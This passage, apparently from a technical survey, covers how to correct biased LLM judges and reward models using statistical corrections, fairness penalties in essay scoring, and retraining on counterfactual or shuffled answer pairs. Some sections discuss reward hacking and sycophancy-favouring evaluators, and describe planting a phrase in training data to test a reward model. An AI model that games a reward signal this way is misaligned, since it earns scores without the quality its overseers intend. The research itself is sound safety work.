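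This is good evidence for PPI++ over the other corrections, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with using human labels alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels in each split would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than those from PPI++. The judges apparently added no precision, which isn't surprising given that J was between 0.14 and 0.46. At a J of 0.14, PPI++ should narrow the interval by only about 1%, and estimating λ could easily widen it by more than that.

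Chen and colleagues also propose an estimator that learns the average human score for each score the judge can give. For pass/fail scores, it is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. It does better when the judge's scores are unevenly spaced, such as when people see a much bigger gap between a 2 and a 3 than between a 1 and a 2. In simulations of this kind, PPI and PPI++ had the right coverage but wider intervals.

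### A simulated improvement hidden by length bias

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that applies PPI++ to small evaluations. One demonstration, from September 2026, simulates a judge with a length bias. A student has built a chatbot for practising job interviews and adds about two dozen plain-writing rules to the prompt that produces written feedback. The rules are real, but Arawjo generated the scores, so the true effect is known. The new prompt improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge gives extra marks for length.

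The judge scored feedback on 60 practice sessions under each prompt. The new prompt scored 0.08 points lower than the old one (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), so the rules seemed to make no difference. The student then labelled the feedback from both prompts on 15 randomly chosen sessions. The corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points for the new prompt (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

The student could correct the grader without suspecting that length was biasing it, but had to label feedback from both prompts. A single rectifier for all the feedback would have shifted both averages by the same amount, leaving the new prompt 0.08 points behind.

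The published example is fairly typical of the simulation. Over 60 random draws, the estimated gain averaged 0.24 points before correction and 1.46 after. But the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of the draws, so 15 labels per prompt may not be enough. That is the minimum the package accepts, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. He also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the answers used for the correction, since the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest.

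Before correction, the judge had looked trustworthy because its agreement with the human labels was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Agreement measures mostly reflect whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones, so a small bias toward one prompt hardly lowers them. In Arawjo's wider simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was usually highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

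The judge's accuracy still determines how much the correction gains from it. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, m labels out of N scored answers are worth about

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

labels without a judge. With 30 labels, 300 scored answers and a ρ² of 0.4, that comes to 47. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge below 0.2.

### An average, not a verdict

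All of these methods correct an average without changing individual verdicts. In the first example, the judge passed 120 incorrect answers out of 1,000 and failed 60 correct ones. The correction removes the net error of 60 answers, or 6 points, but doesn't identify any of the 180 wrong verdicts. If 75% of the answers had been correct and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, it would have wrongly passed 75 and wrongly failed 75, so its pass rate would have needed no correction despite 150 wrong verdicts.

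Subtracting the rectifier from every score wouldn't help either, because the order of the answers would stay the same. Best-of-N selection would pick the same response, and a language model trained on the scores would learn to prefer the same features. Although a labelled sample can show that a new model is better than an old one, it can't make a biased judge a good source of rewards.

Errors can also cancel between groups, as with the judge that was calibrated on average but too favourable to longer answers.

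### Group differences in essay scoring

Errors of this kind are a serious problem in exams, where every candidate gets a mark. Testing organisations therefore compare average machine and human scores within groups of test takers. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) describes the usual measure, the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. This measure is unreliable for small groups. With 25 essays and a correlation of 0.7 between human and machine scores, its standard error is about 0.15, which is large enough to hide a meaningful gap or create a false one.

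In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores* (2019), Yao, Haberman and Zhang look for one scoring formula that treats the groups more evenly. Subtracting a separate rectifier from each group's scores is the more obvious fix, but it could give two identical essays different marks depending on the writer's group.

Their starting point is best linear prediction, which estimates a candidate's true score, meaning the average the candidate would get over many essays and examiners. The prediction is a weighted sum of human marks and machine-measured features, such as the rate of grammatical errors. Ordinarily the weights are those that make the squared prediction error as small as possible. The penalized version adds a cost for treating groups differently. In simplified form, it minimises

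average of (prediction − true score)² + c × sum over groups of (group's average prediction − group's average true score)²

Suppose a vocabulary feature makes predictions more accurate overall but puts one group's average 0.3 marks too high. The same formula applies to everyone, whatever the value of c. When c is zero, the feature keeps its full weight. As c increases, the formula relies less on vocabulary and more on the human marks, so the group's advantage shrinks and the predictions become somewhat less accurate.

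Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays*, tried this on writing tests from the TOEFL iBT, the GRE and Praxis. Machine features improved the predictions, and the penalty reduced differences between groups. Unlike PPI, the method changes individual marks, but it can still mark a particular essay wrongly, and it protects only the groups the analyst includes in the penalty. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) lists alternatives, including removing features that cause trouble for particular groups and adding extra copies of a small group's essays to the training data.

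A grader's errors can differ between groups even when the grader doesn't respond to group membership. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) found that a small language model trained to score essays gave lower-scoring groups higher marks than human examiners did. The paper's likely explanation is that the model pulls its predictions toward the overall average. The pass/fail judge from the first example would do something similar. If 40% of one group and 80% of another deserved to pass, it would pass 54% of the first group and 78% of the second, even with the same sensitivity and specificity for both.

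Graders also differ in which groups they misjudge. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* compared three types of essay scorer that predate LLM judges and found different biases across gender, race and socioeconomic status. An adjustment fitted to one scorer may therefore be wrong for another.

Recent evidence suggests that LLM graders rely on surface features more than people do. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) measured 33 such features, including word count, readability and sentence structure. Marks from a weighted combination of models correlated reliably with 20 of them, while human marks correlated reliably with five. Some of the difference may arise because combining several models' marks reduces the random error that weakens correlations. The marks also depended on these features more strongly at some institutions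 than at others.

Arawjo shows how such errors can produce a false result. He had six LLM judges score 860 essays, written on four topics by American students learning English, and averaged their scores. Trained human raters gave the four topics nearly the same average score (p = 0.47). The judges overrated one topic by 0.15 on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, which made the differences between topics look highly significant (p = 0.0002). The judges' agreement with human ratings on a sample of 30 essays per topic was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". After a PPI correction based on the same sample, the differences were no longer significant (p = 0.31).

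He repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples. The corrected procedure led to a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as using only the 30 human ratings per topic. Including the judges made the estimates more precise. In the original sample, 30 human ratings per topic combined with the judges were about as informative as 47 human ratings alone.

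## Retraining evaluators on counterfactual pairs

Correcting an evaluator's average score does not change the biased scores it gave individual answers. Data intervention changes those scores by retraining the evaluator, often on answers that a language model has rewritten to add padding, jargon or flattery. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation.

### Building the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues use a typical pipeline for reward models:

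1. Choose a feature, such as jargon, and check which answers in an existing preference dataset have it.
2. Select pairs in which neither the chosen nor the rejected answer has it.
3. Have a language model (here GPT-4o) rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, changing as little else as possible.
4. Pair the rewritten answer with the original chosen one, and label the chosen one as better.
5. Mix in ordinary preference pairs if needed, then continue training the reward model on the result.

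Retraining on counterfactual pairs takes little data. The retraining used 500 to 1,000 rewritten answers per feature, whereas the reward models' original training set had about 80,000 pairs. It added ordinary comparisons from Arena only for jargon and list formatting, 250 for each.

In an invented example, a user asks why bread goes stale in the fridge.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Cold makes the starch in bread firm up faster. Keep it at room temperature or freeze it. |
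| Rejected | The fridge dries it out, so wrap it tightly. |
| Rejected, rewritten | Refrigeration induces moisture desorption from the crumb matrix, so apply a vapour-impermeable barrier. |

The new training pair consists of the first and third answers. If the reward model overrates technical language, it may score the third answer higher, and training on the pair will raise the first answer's score relative to the third's.

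These two answers differ in accuracy as well as jargon, so they are not a strict counterfactual pair. The second and third answers would be closer to one, but the right label for them is less obvious. Labeling them a tie would teach the reward model that jargon makes no difference, while marking the third answer as worse would teach it that jargon is a fault. Using the chosen answer makes the label safer, because people already preferred it. But the jargon is then always in the losing answer, and a reward model can fit the data by penalizing jargon instead of ignoring it.

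### Comparing evaluators with people

Before retraining, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far evaluators differed from people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon were one-sentence questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion an answer could agree with, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical art. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

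GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each question, one with more of the feature being studied. Three people compared the versions, and the majority's choice became the label. For vagueness, the questions needed expertise, so the three were the researchers themselves, which makes those labels less independent.

The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was in about half of pairs. Three LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

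Reward models and people can have similar overall rates and still disagree on many pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, but the people also differed from one another. The paper's measure of human agreement gives 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one split, so three people voting at random would average 75%. Human agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so the majority's verdict on any single pair was mostly noise for these two features, and no evaluator could have matched it closely. Agreement was higher for jargon (77%), lists (81%) and vagueness (86%).

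The biases probably come in part from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such tendencies. Across the five sets of test pairs, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

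### What retraining changed

Retraining reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also brought reward models closer to people in how often they preferred the version with more of the feature, cutting the average gap from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Results for individual features varied much more, as the table shows (in percentage points).

| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for change in disagreement |
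|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for the whole average improvement. Averaged over the other three features, disagreement rose by 1.7 points.

For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models preferred lists exactly as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove, and retraining pushed the models below the human rate. This explanation is plausible because the training pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, whether or not people like it. However, both intervals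 include zero, so the increases may be due to chance.

A developer can reduce this risk by first comparing the evaluator with people, then retraining it only on the features it overrates. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this by retraining reward models on a pooled set of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The retrained models preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon about 23% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Both rates were much closer to the human rates than before retraining. Performance on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

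### Shuffling answers between prompts

The pipeline above needs a named feature and a rewriter, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use neither in *RRM*. They reason that an answer's quality depends on the prompt, whereas features such as length and bold text stay the same across prompts. Moving an answer to a different prompt therefore removes its quality but keeps its style.

Each prompt keeps its own two answers and gets four more, the chosen and rejected answers to two other prompts picked at random. This gives 14 new pairs. In eight of them, only one answer is on topic, and it wins. In the other six, both answers are off topic, and the label is a tie.

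In the original data, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, so a reward model could do fairly well just by preferring longer answers. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the winners and the losers each include equal numbers of originally chosen and originally rejected answers, so length no longer predicts the result. The ties discourage style preferences more directly, since one off-topic answer may be much longer than the other without being any better.

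Most of the new pairs are so easy that a reward model would learn little from them. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding them enlarged the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

The new reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for an ordinary one. Accuracy in the hardest chat category rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but that gain is hard to interpret. The shorter answer is usually the right one in that category, so losing a preference for length would raise the score by itself. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in maths and coding, so there was less to correct.

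A second experiment provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then trained one reward model the ordinary way and another on shuffled data. They then added the phrase to a random share of new answers and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained on shuffled data picked answers with the phrase less often, although nothing in its training had identified the phrase as a bias.

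The method can't isolate a feature that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with a user's opinion, because the agreement disappears when the answer is moved to another prompt. The theory also has a gap. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the shuffled pairs eliminate the influence of style, but a flexible reward model could fit all the data by preferring on-topic answers and, when both are on topic, choosing the longer one. The original pairs are still in the training set and would reward this rule. The experiment with the planted phrase suggests that shuffling helps in practice, but it doesn't rule out some dependence of this kind.

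### Teaching quality as well as indifference to style

Shuffling teaches a reward model what to ignore, but little about quality beyond staying on topic. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds examples of quality differences. Its method, Crome, uses two types of pair.

Crome uses causal and neutral pairs, and neither type requires anyone to specify a bias. For causal pairs, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of those attributes better or worse, and the better version is labeled the winner. For neutral pairs, Crome puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, much as Liu and colleagues do.

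The causal pairs use the ordinary training loss. For a tie, the loss is

tie loss = −½ × [log P(A beats B) + log P(B beats A)]

with the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 when one answer leads by two points, so training pulls the scores together.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the version of Crome that compares two answers directly scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for shuffling alone and 81.2% for ordinary training. Its biggest gains over shuffling were in safety (87.1% versus 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% versus 87.3%). In the hardest chat category, Crome beat shuffling in only three of six comparisons. This suggests that the causal pairs mainly help a reward model recognise good content.

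Results on reWordBench support the same conclusion. This benchmark alters RewardBench's examples without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or inserting irrelevant text. Crome was up to 9.1 points more accurate than the alternatives. But Crome lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy, and shuffling lost 21.5%. Most of Crome's advantage on the altered examples therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the originals, and only a small part comes from greater resistance to the changes.

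Still, every version trained with neutral pairs was more robust than one trained on causal pairs alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making neutral pairs by paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions a tie. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which would make the tie label wrong. Moving existing answers to an unrelated question avoids that problem because it requires no rewriting.

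### Training judges on many biases

*OffsetBias* (2024) is an earlier attempt to train evaluators against several biases at once. The rejected answers in its training data contain serious errors but have attractive surface qualities. On a test of 80 handwritten cases, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters scored 51.2% before training, 66.3% after training on ordinary preference data, and 85.0% when the training also included the OffsetBias examples. On the length cases, most of the improvement came from the ordinary data, which raised the score from 23.5% to 76.5%. Adding the OffsetBias examples raised it to 85.3%.

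Reber and colleagues tested a reward model trained on this data and found that its length bias had decreased less than a simple comparison of averages suggested. They also found signs that the training had made the model penalize complexity.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object that the OffsetBias examples are built around general errors instead of particular biases. They created JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases. Seven concern an answer's style, including its length, confidence and emotional tone. The others concern answer order, signs of the writer's gender or race, and cues around the answers, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of them.

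For the style biases, a language model rewrites both answers in a pair, adding the stylistic feature to the worse one and weakening it in the better one. The main measure is the share of an evaluator's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. This share was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This measure includes some noise. One Skywork reward model scored 11.4% because 288 correct verdicts became wrong, but 243 wrong verdicts also became correct. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056), so a score near 10% does not necessarily indicate much bias.

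To make training data, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write new rejected answers that contained subtle errors and displayed a target bias. They trained an LLM judge in two stages, first on example judgments with written reasoning, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They trained reward models to score the chosen answer above both the original rejected answer and the new ones.

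| Evaluator | Training data | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on biased pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen judge | With OffsetBias | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen judge | With targeted biases | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen reward model | With OffsetBias | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 |
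| Qwen reward model | With targeted biases | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama reward model | With OffsetBias | 27.7 | 78.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama reward model | With targeted biases | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 |

The training method also changed between rows, but most of the improvement came from the data. When Zhou and colleagues kept the Qwen reward model's ordinary training method and added only the targeted examples, the share of overturned verdicts fell from 33.3% to 14.4%.

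The retrained evaluators may have learned to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer. An evaluator that ignored the features would be about equally accurate on the original and biased pairs, but the last two columns show that the retrained evaluators were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the biased ones. In both the training data and the test, the style features appear in the worse answer, so penalising them improves the score. The test can't reveal this overcorrection because it has no pairs in which the stylish or detailed answer is better. Fein and colleagues tested length both ways, with the longer answer as the better one and as the worse one, and found that four newer reward models penalised verbosity.

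Some of the gap may instead come from how Zhou and colleagues built the test. They dropped rewritten pairs if a strong judge no longer preferred the better answer, so the remaining pairs may have been easier than the originals.

Beyond a certain point, adding more bias examples made the LLM judge worse. With one bias example for every four ordinary pairs, the judge had 10.8% of its correct verdicts overturned and agreed with RewardBench's labels 79.7% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 11.9% were overturned and agreement fell to 75.2%. On RMB, another preference benchmark, agreement fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues think that too many bias examples dilute the information about quality in the ordinary pairs.

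### When the rewrite changes more than one feature

Methods that rewrite answers assume that each rewrite changes only the target feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer without changing anything else, which is almost impossible. In their example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day, examples of suitable activities and an effect on the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers would find the longer version more useful, so labelling such answers as worse would teach a reward model to penalize information as well as padding.

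A rewriter may also tidy an answer without being asked, but Reber and colleagues' double rewriting can remove this kind of error. In their experiment with film reviews, one review full of typos opened with a vowel and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to open with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that opening with a vowel costs two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to open with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore shows no effect, which is correct. In symbols, for an original answer y that has the feature,

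effect = R(rewrite of the rewrite, feature restored) − R(first rewrite, feature removed)

where R is the reward. Averaging over many answers gives the estimate.

Unintended changes cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions and change the reward by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. Fixing typos plausibly meets both conditions. Adding facts does not meet the first, because a rewriter adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one. The two rewrites then differ in both information and length, and a second rewrite can't separate their effects.

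Double rewriting is also more common in measurement than in training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it for their test pairs, but each of their training pairs matched an original chosen answer with a losing answer that GPT-4o had rewritten. GPT-4o's typical phrasing would appear more often in the losing answers, and a reward model could learn to penalize it. Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen answers as well would remove this clue.

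Labels can also be wrong if a rewrite improves the answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a user says they want to argue, and the chosen answer politely agrees and asks for a topic. GPT-4o was supposed to write a worse answer with attractive formatting, but instead wrote a useful guide to debating. A check by GPT-4o caught this case and removed 11.9% of all the generated examples. Two doctoral students then reviewed 100 of the remaining examples and judged that the intended bias was present in 87 and that the chosen answer was still better in 96. Those are good results for automatically generated data, although the sample included only about 14 examples of each bias.

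### When the rewrites are too narrow

Even accurate rewrites can fail if they are all of one kind. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied this in an older use of counterfactual data, where people make small edits that reverse a text's correct label. One task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. For example, "the children are eating something" follows from a caption that mentions two children eating pizza, but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the statement false. A model trained on many such edits might learn to check the verb and overlook a change from "two" children to "three".

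Joshi and He explain the problem with a linear model. Each example has genuine features, which always relate to the label in the same way, and spurious features, which happen to correlate with it in the training data. An ideal edit reverses the label and all the genuine features but leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious feature appears once with each label, so the regression gives it no weight. But if the edit reverses only some of the genuine features, the remaining ones also appear once with each label, so the regression gives them no weight either.

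The result can be worse than using no edited examples at all. In a simple version of the model, Joshi and He calculate that this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal. (Solving their equations directly gives a threshold of 50%.)

Joshi and He's experiments show the same pattern. They trained a language model on 1,400 examples, half of them edited by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on new examples with insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But it did worse than the ordinary model on examples edited by replacing words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and by adding or removing a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%). When they included more types of edit without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on a different dataset improved.

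Edited data can strengthen a bias. In the original dataset, statements containing words like "not" were more likely to contradict the text they came with. The edited examples strengthened this correlation, probably because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On statements that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edited data and 63.3% without it.

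The linear result doesn't transfer directly to reward models. When a reward model compares two versions of an answer, an unedited feature is the same in both, so the pair provides no evidence for or against it. The experimental finding is more relevant. For instance, a reward model trained on answers padded with repetition may still overrate answers padded with disclaimers.

*HARVE* (2026) provides some support for this concern. It covers 13 patterns of reward hacking, or earning a high score without the quality the score is meant to measure. Like Fein and colleagues' projection, its method finds directions from contrasting pairs and removes them without retraining, but it edits the final scoring layer instead of the activations. The method outperformed retraining in tests on eight reward models. The analysis also suggests that several directions together capture hacking better than isolated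 surface features do, so examples of a single surface feature may not be enough.

A rewriter can also make the data less varied by choosing the most likely interpretation of a text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product should not affect the prediction, so the developer adds versions of each review with the opposite opinion and the same label. In the example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. The sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone when they dislike a product and in a neutral tone when they like it.

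Given a positive review, the rewriter assumes that the writer is straightforward and likes the product, so it produces a negative version. This is right 90% of the time. But the writer could also be sarcastic and dislike the product, in which case the opposite review would be neutral. Since the rewriter never produces that neutral version, the classifier learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but may still treat neutral ones differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that this kind of guessing does not in general make a classifier ignore the feature it is meant to ignore, however many examples the rewriter produces.

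Their remedy is to generate a version for every plausible interpretation, or to sample interpretations according to how likely they are. For sycophancy, a rewriter told only to sound more agreeable will probably open most answers with a compliment. A developer could also ask for answers that omit an inconvenient fact or quietly adopt the user's mistaken premise, so that the evaluator doesn't just learn to mark down compliments.

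## The same biased score corrected both ways

A regression estimates length bias by comparing answers that happen to differ in length, while a rewrite estimates it by changing the length of one answer and keeping everything else the same, as far as the rewriter can. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same evaluator, and a simple linear model shows why.

### A linear example

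Suppose every answer has a quality q and a length l, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is r, so answers one unit longer are on average r units better. The evaluator recognises quality perfectly but adds a bonus of b for each unit of length:

score = q + b·l

A regression of score on length finds a slope of b + r, because longer answers collect the bonus and are also better. Subtracting that slope leaves

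q + b·l − (b + r)·l = q − r·l

The bonus is gone, but the corrected score now penalises each unit of length by r. This penalty doesn't depend on b, so an evaluator with almost no bias ends up with the same corrected scores as a badly biased one.

A clean rewrite adds one unit of length l without changing the quality q, so the score rises by exactly b. Subtracting b·l from every score leaves q. Retraining the evaluator until it scores the original and the rewrite equally has the same result, if the training works perfectly.

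The table shows how well each score correlates with true quality in two cases.

| Score | Strong bias (b = 0.5, r = 0.3) | Weak bias (b = 0.2, r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Corrected by regression | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Corrected with clean rewrites | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the weak-bias case, an answer that is one unit longer than its rival and 0.4 units better leads by 0.6 before any correction. The regression slope is 0.8, so subtraction puts it 0.2 behind, and the worse answer wins.

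### When subtraction helps

To find the point at which subtraction starts to help, split length into r·q, the part that quality predicts, and a remainder e that has nothing to do with quality. Replacing l with r·q + e gives

uncorrected score = (1 + br)·q + b·e

score after subtraction = (1 − r²)·q − r·e

A score tracks quality more closely when its e term is small relative to its q term. For positive b and r, subtraction therefore helps when r / (1 − r²) is less than b / (1 + br), which rearranges to

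b > r / (1 − 2r²)

With r = 0.3, subtraction helps only if the bonus exceeds 0.37, so it helps an evaluator with a bonus of 0.5. With r = 0.6, the threshold is 2.14, so a unit of length would have to add more than twice as much to the score as a unit of quality. Once r reaches about 0.71, subtraction makes the score worse however large the bonus is.

If r is zero, as Huang and colleagues assume in their reward curve, any bonus should be subtracted. If r is positive, the right share of the slope to subtract is b / (b + r), which is 63% in the strong-bias case and 25% in the weak-bias case. An analyst can get only the sum b + r from the scores alone, and so can't determine which share to use.

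A negative r can hide a bias completely. If answers get 0.3 units worse for each unit of length and the evaluator adds a bonus of 0.3 per unit, the slope is zero and the regression makes no correction.

*Reward Bias Substitution* defines the same subtraction for several features at once and describes it as associational. It removes the part of the score that the features predict in a given set of outputs, which may be more or less than the part they cause.

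### When the rewrite adds quality

Rewriters often add useful content along with length. Suppose the added text brings d units of real quality per unit of length. The score then rises by b + d, and removing that whole amount leaves

q + b·l − (b + d)·l = q − d·l

This has the same form as the regression's result, with d in place of r. If neither is negative, rewriting gives the more accurate score when d is smaller than r, and regression does when d is larger. If d is 0.4, the score corrected by rewriting has a correlation of 0.92 with quality in both cases. That is worse than regression in the strong-bias case and much better in the weak-bias case.

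Rewriting can also be worse than leaving the score uncorrected. By the same algebra, it helps only when d is less than b / (1 + 2br). This limit is 0.38 in the strong-bias case but 0.16 in the weak-bias case, because a small bias leaves little room for error in measuring it.

The two errors have different sources. The correlation r is a property of the answers in the batch, so refining the regression on those scores won't change it. A developer can reduce d by giving the rewriter better instructions or by discarding rewrites that people find more useful than the originals. But d is negative if the padding makes answers worse. The score then rises by less than b, and the correction leaves some of the bonus in place.

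That applies when the training data treat the two versions as equally good. If the data always mark the longer version as worse, the evaluator may learn to penalise length even when the rewrites are clean. This may have happened with the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

### When the evaluator misjudges quality

The example so far assumes that the evaluator measures quality exactly. Suppose instead that its judgment of quality contains random error with the same variance as quality. In the weak-bias case, the uncorrected score has a correlation of 0.74 with quality. Subtracting the length effect estimated by regression lowers this to 0.50, and removing exactly the right bonus lowers it to 0.71. Removing the right bonus still lowers the correlation because length is correlated with quality, so the bonus partly made up for the error in the evaluator's judgment.

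This may be what happened to the evaluator of maths solutions studied by Li and colleagues. Short solutions were more often correct, and a length correction lowered the chance that a random correct solution outscored a random incorrect one from 95.9% to 94.1%, even though the correction was estimated separately for correct and incorrect solutions. Li and colleagues accepted the loss because a model trained on the uncorrected scores could learn to shorten its solutions without making them more correct. A small drop in accuracy after a correction therefore does not prove overcorrection.

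### What a model-identity term changes

Leaderboard regressions also include a term for each model. This term absorbs the model's average quality, so the length coefficient depends only on how results vary between a model's longer and shorter answers. If quality rises by w per unit of length within a model's own answers, the coefficient is b + w, and subtracting the length effect leaves q − w·l.

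Including model terms in the regression helps when length and quality are linked mostly because strong models write more. Suppose r is 0.6 across all answers but w is only 0.1. With a length bonus of 0.2, the correction raises the score's correlation with quality from 0.990 to 0.996. A regression without the model terms would lower it to 0.80.

However, the model terms don't isolate b. If each model writes at length only when there is more to say, w may be as large as r or larger. Human ratings of quality would solve the problem, because adding an accurate measure of q to the regression would make the length coefficient exactly b. But an analyst who had such ratings for every answer would have little need for the evaluator.

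Per-prompt terms work similarly, since they limit the comparison to answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues point out that developers usually check length corrections on data pooled across prompts. A correction can remove the pooled correlation and still leave a length preference among the answers to a single prompt.

### Experiments that tried both

Few experiments have compared a post-hoc correction with a retrained evaluator on the same test. One of the most direct is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. LLM judges compared each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The post-hoc method, reweighting, fits a logistic regression that predicts each source's reference labels from these comparisons. It changes the importance of each attribute without changing the judge.

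The alternative was to fine-tune the judge with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Both methods learned from the same three quarters of the data, and the table shows their percentage agreement with the labels on the remaining quarter.

| Judge | Unadapted | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all training labels | Reweighted, all training labels |
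|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

Reweighting did best for all four judges with 256 labels per source, but fine-tuning did best for three of them with the full training set of about 37,500 pairs. Cao and colleagues suggest that a few hundred labels give fine-tuning too little evidence about what to change, while reweighting has only 87 numbers to learn. With more data, fine-tuning can learn things that a weighted sum of fixed attributes can't represent.

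The experiment tests how well a judge adapts to a set of labels, which is different from removing a bias. The labels tended to favour wordier answers in one source, Nectar, and less wordy ones in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that matches both sources well has learned both preferences. In a third source, RM-Bench, the style differences were so clear that several reweighted judges reached almost perfect agreement with the labels. Without RM-Bench, the average gain from reweighting across 21 judges fell from 5.5 points to 4.0.

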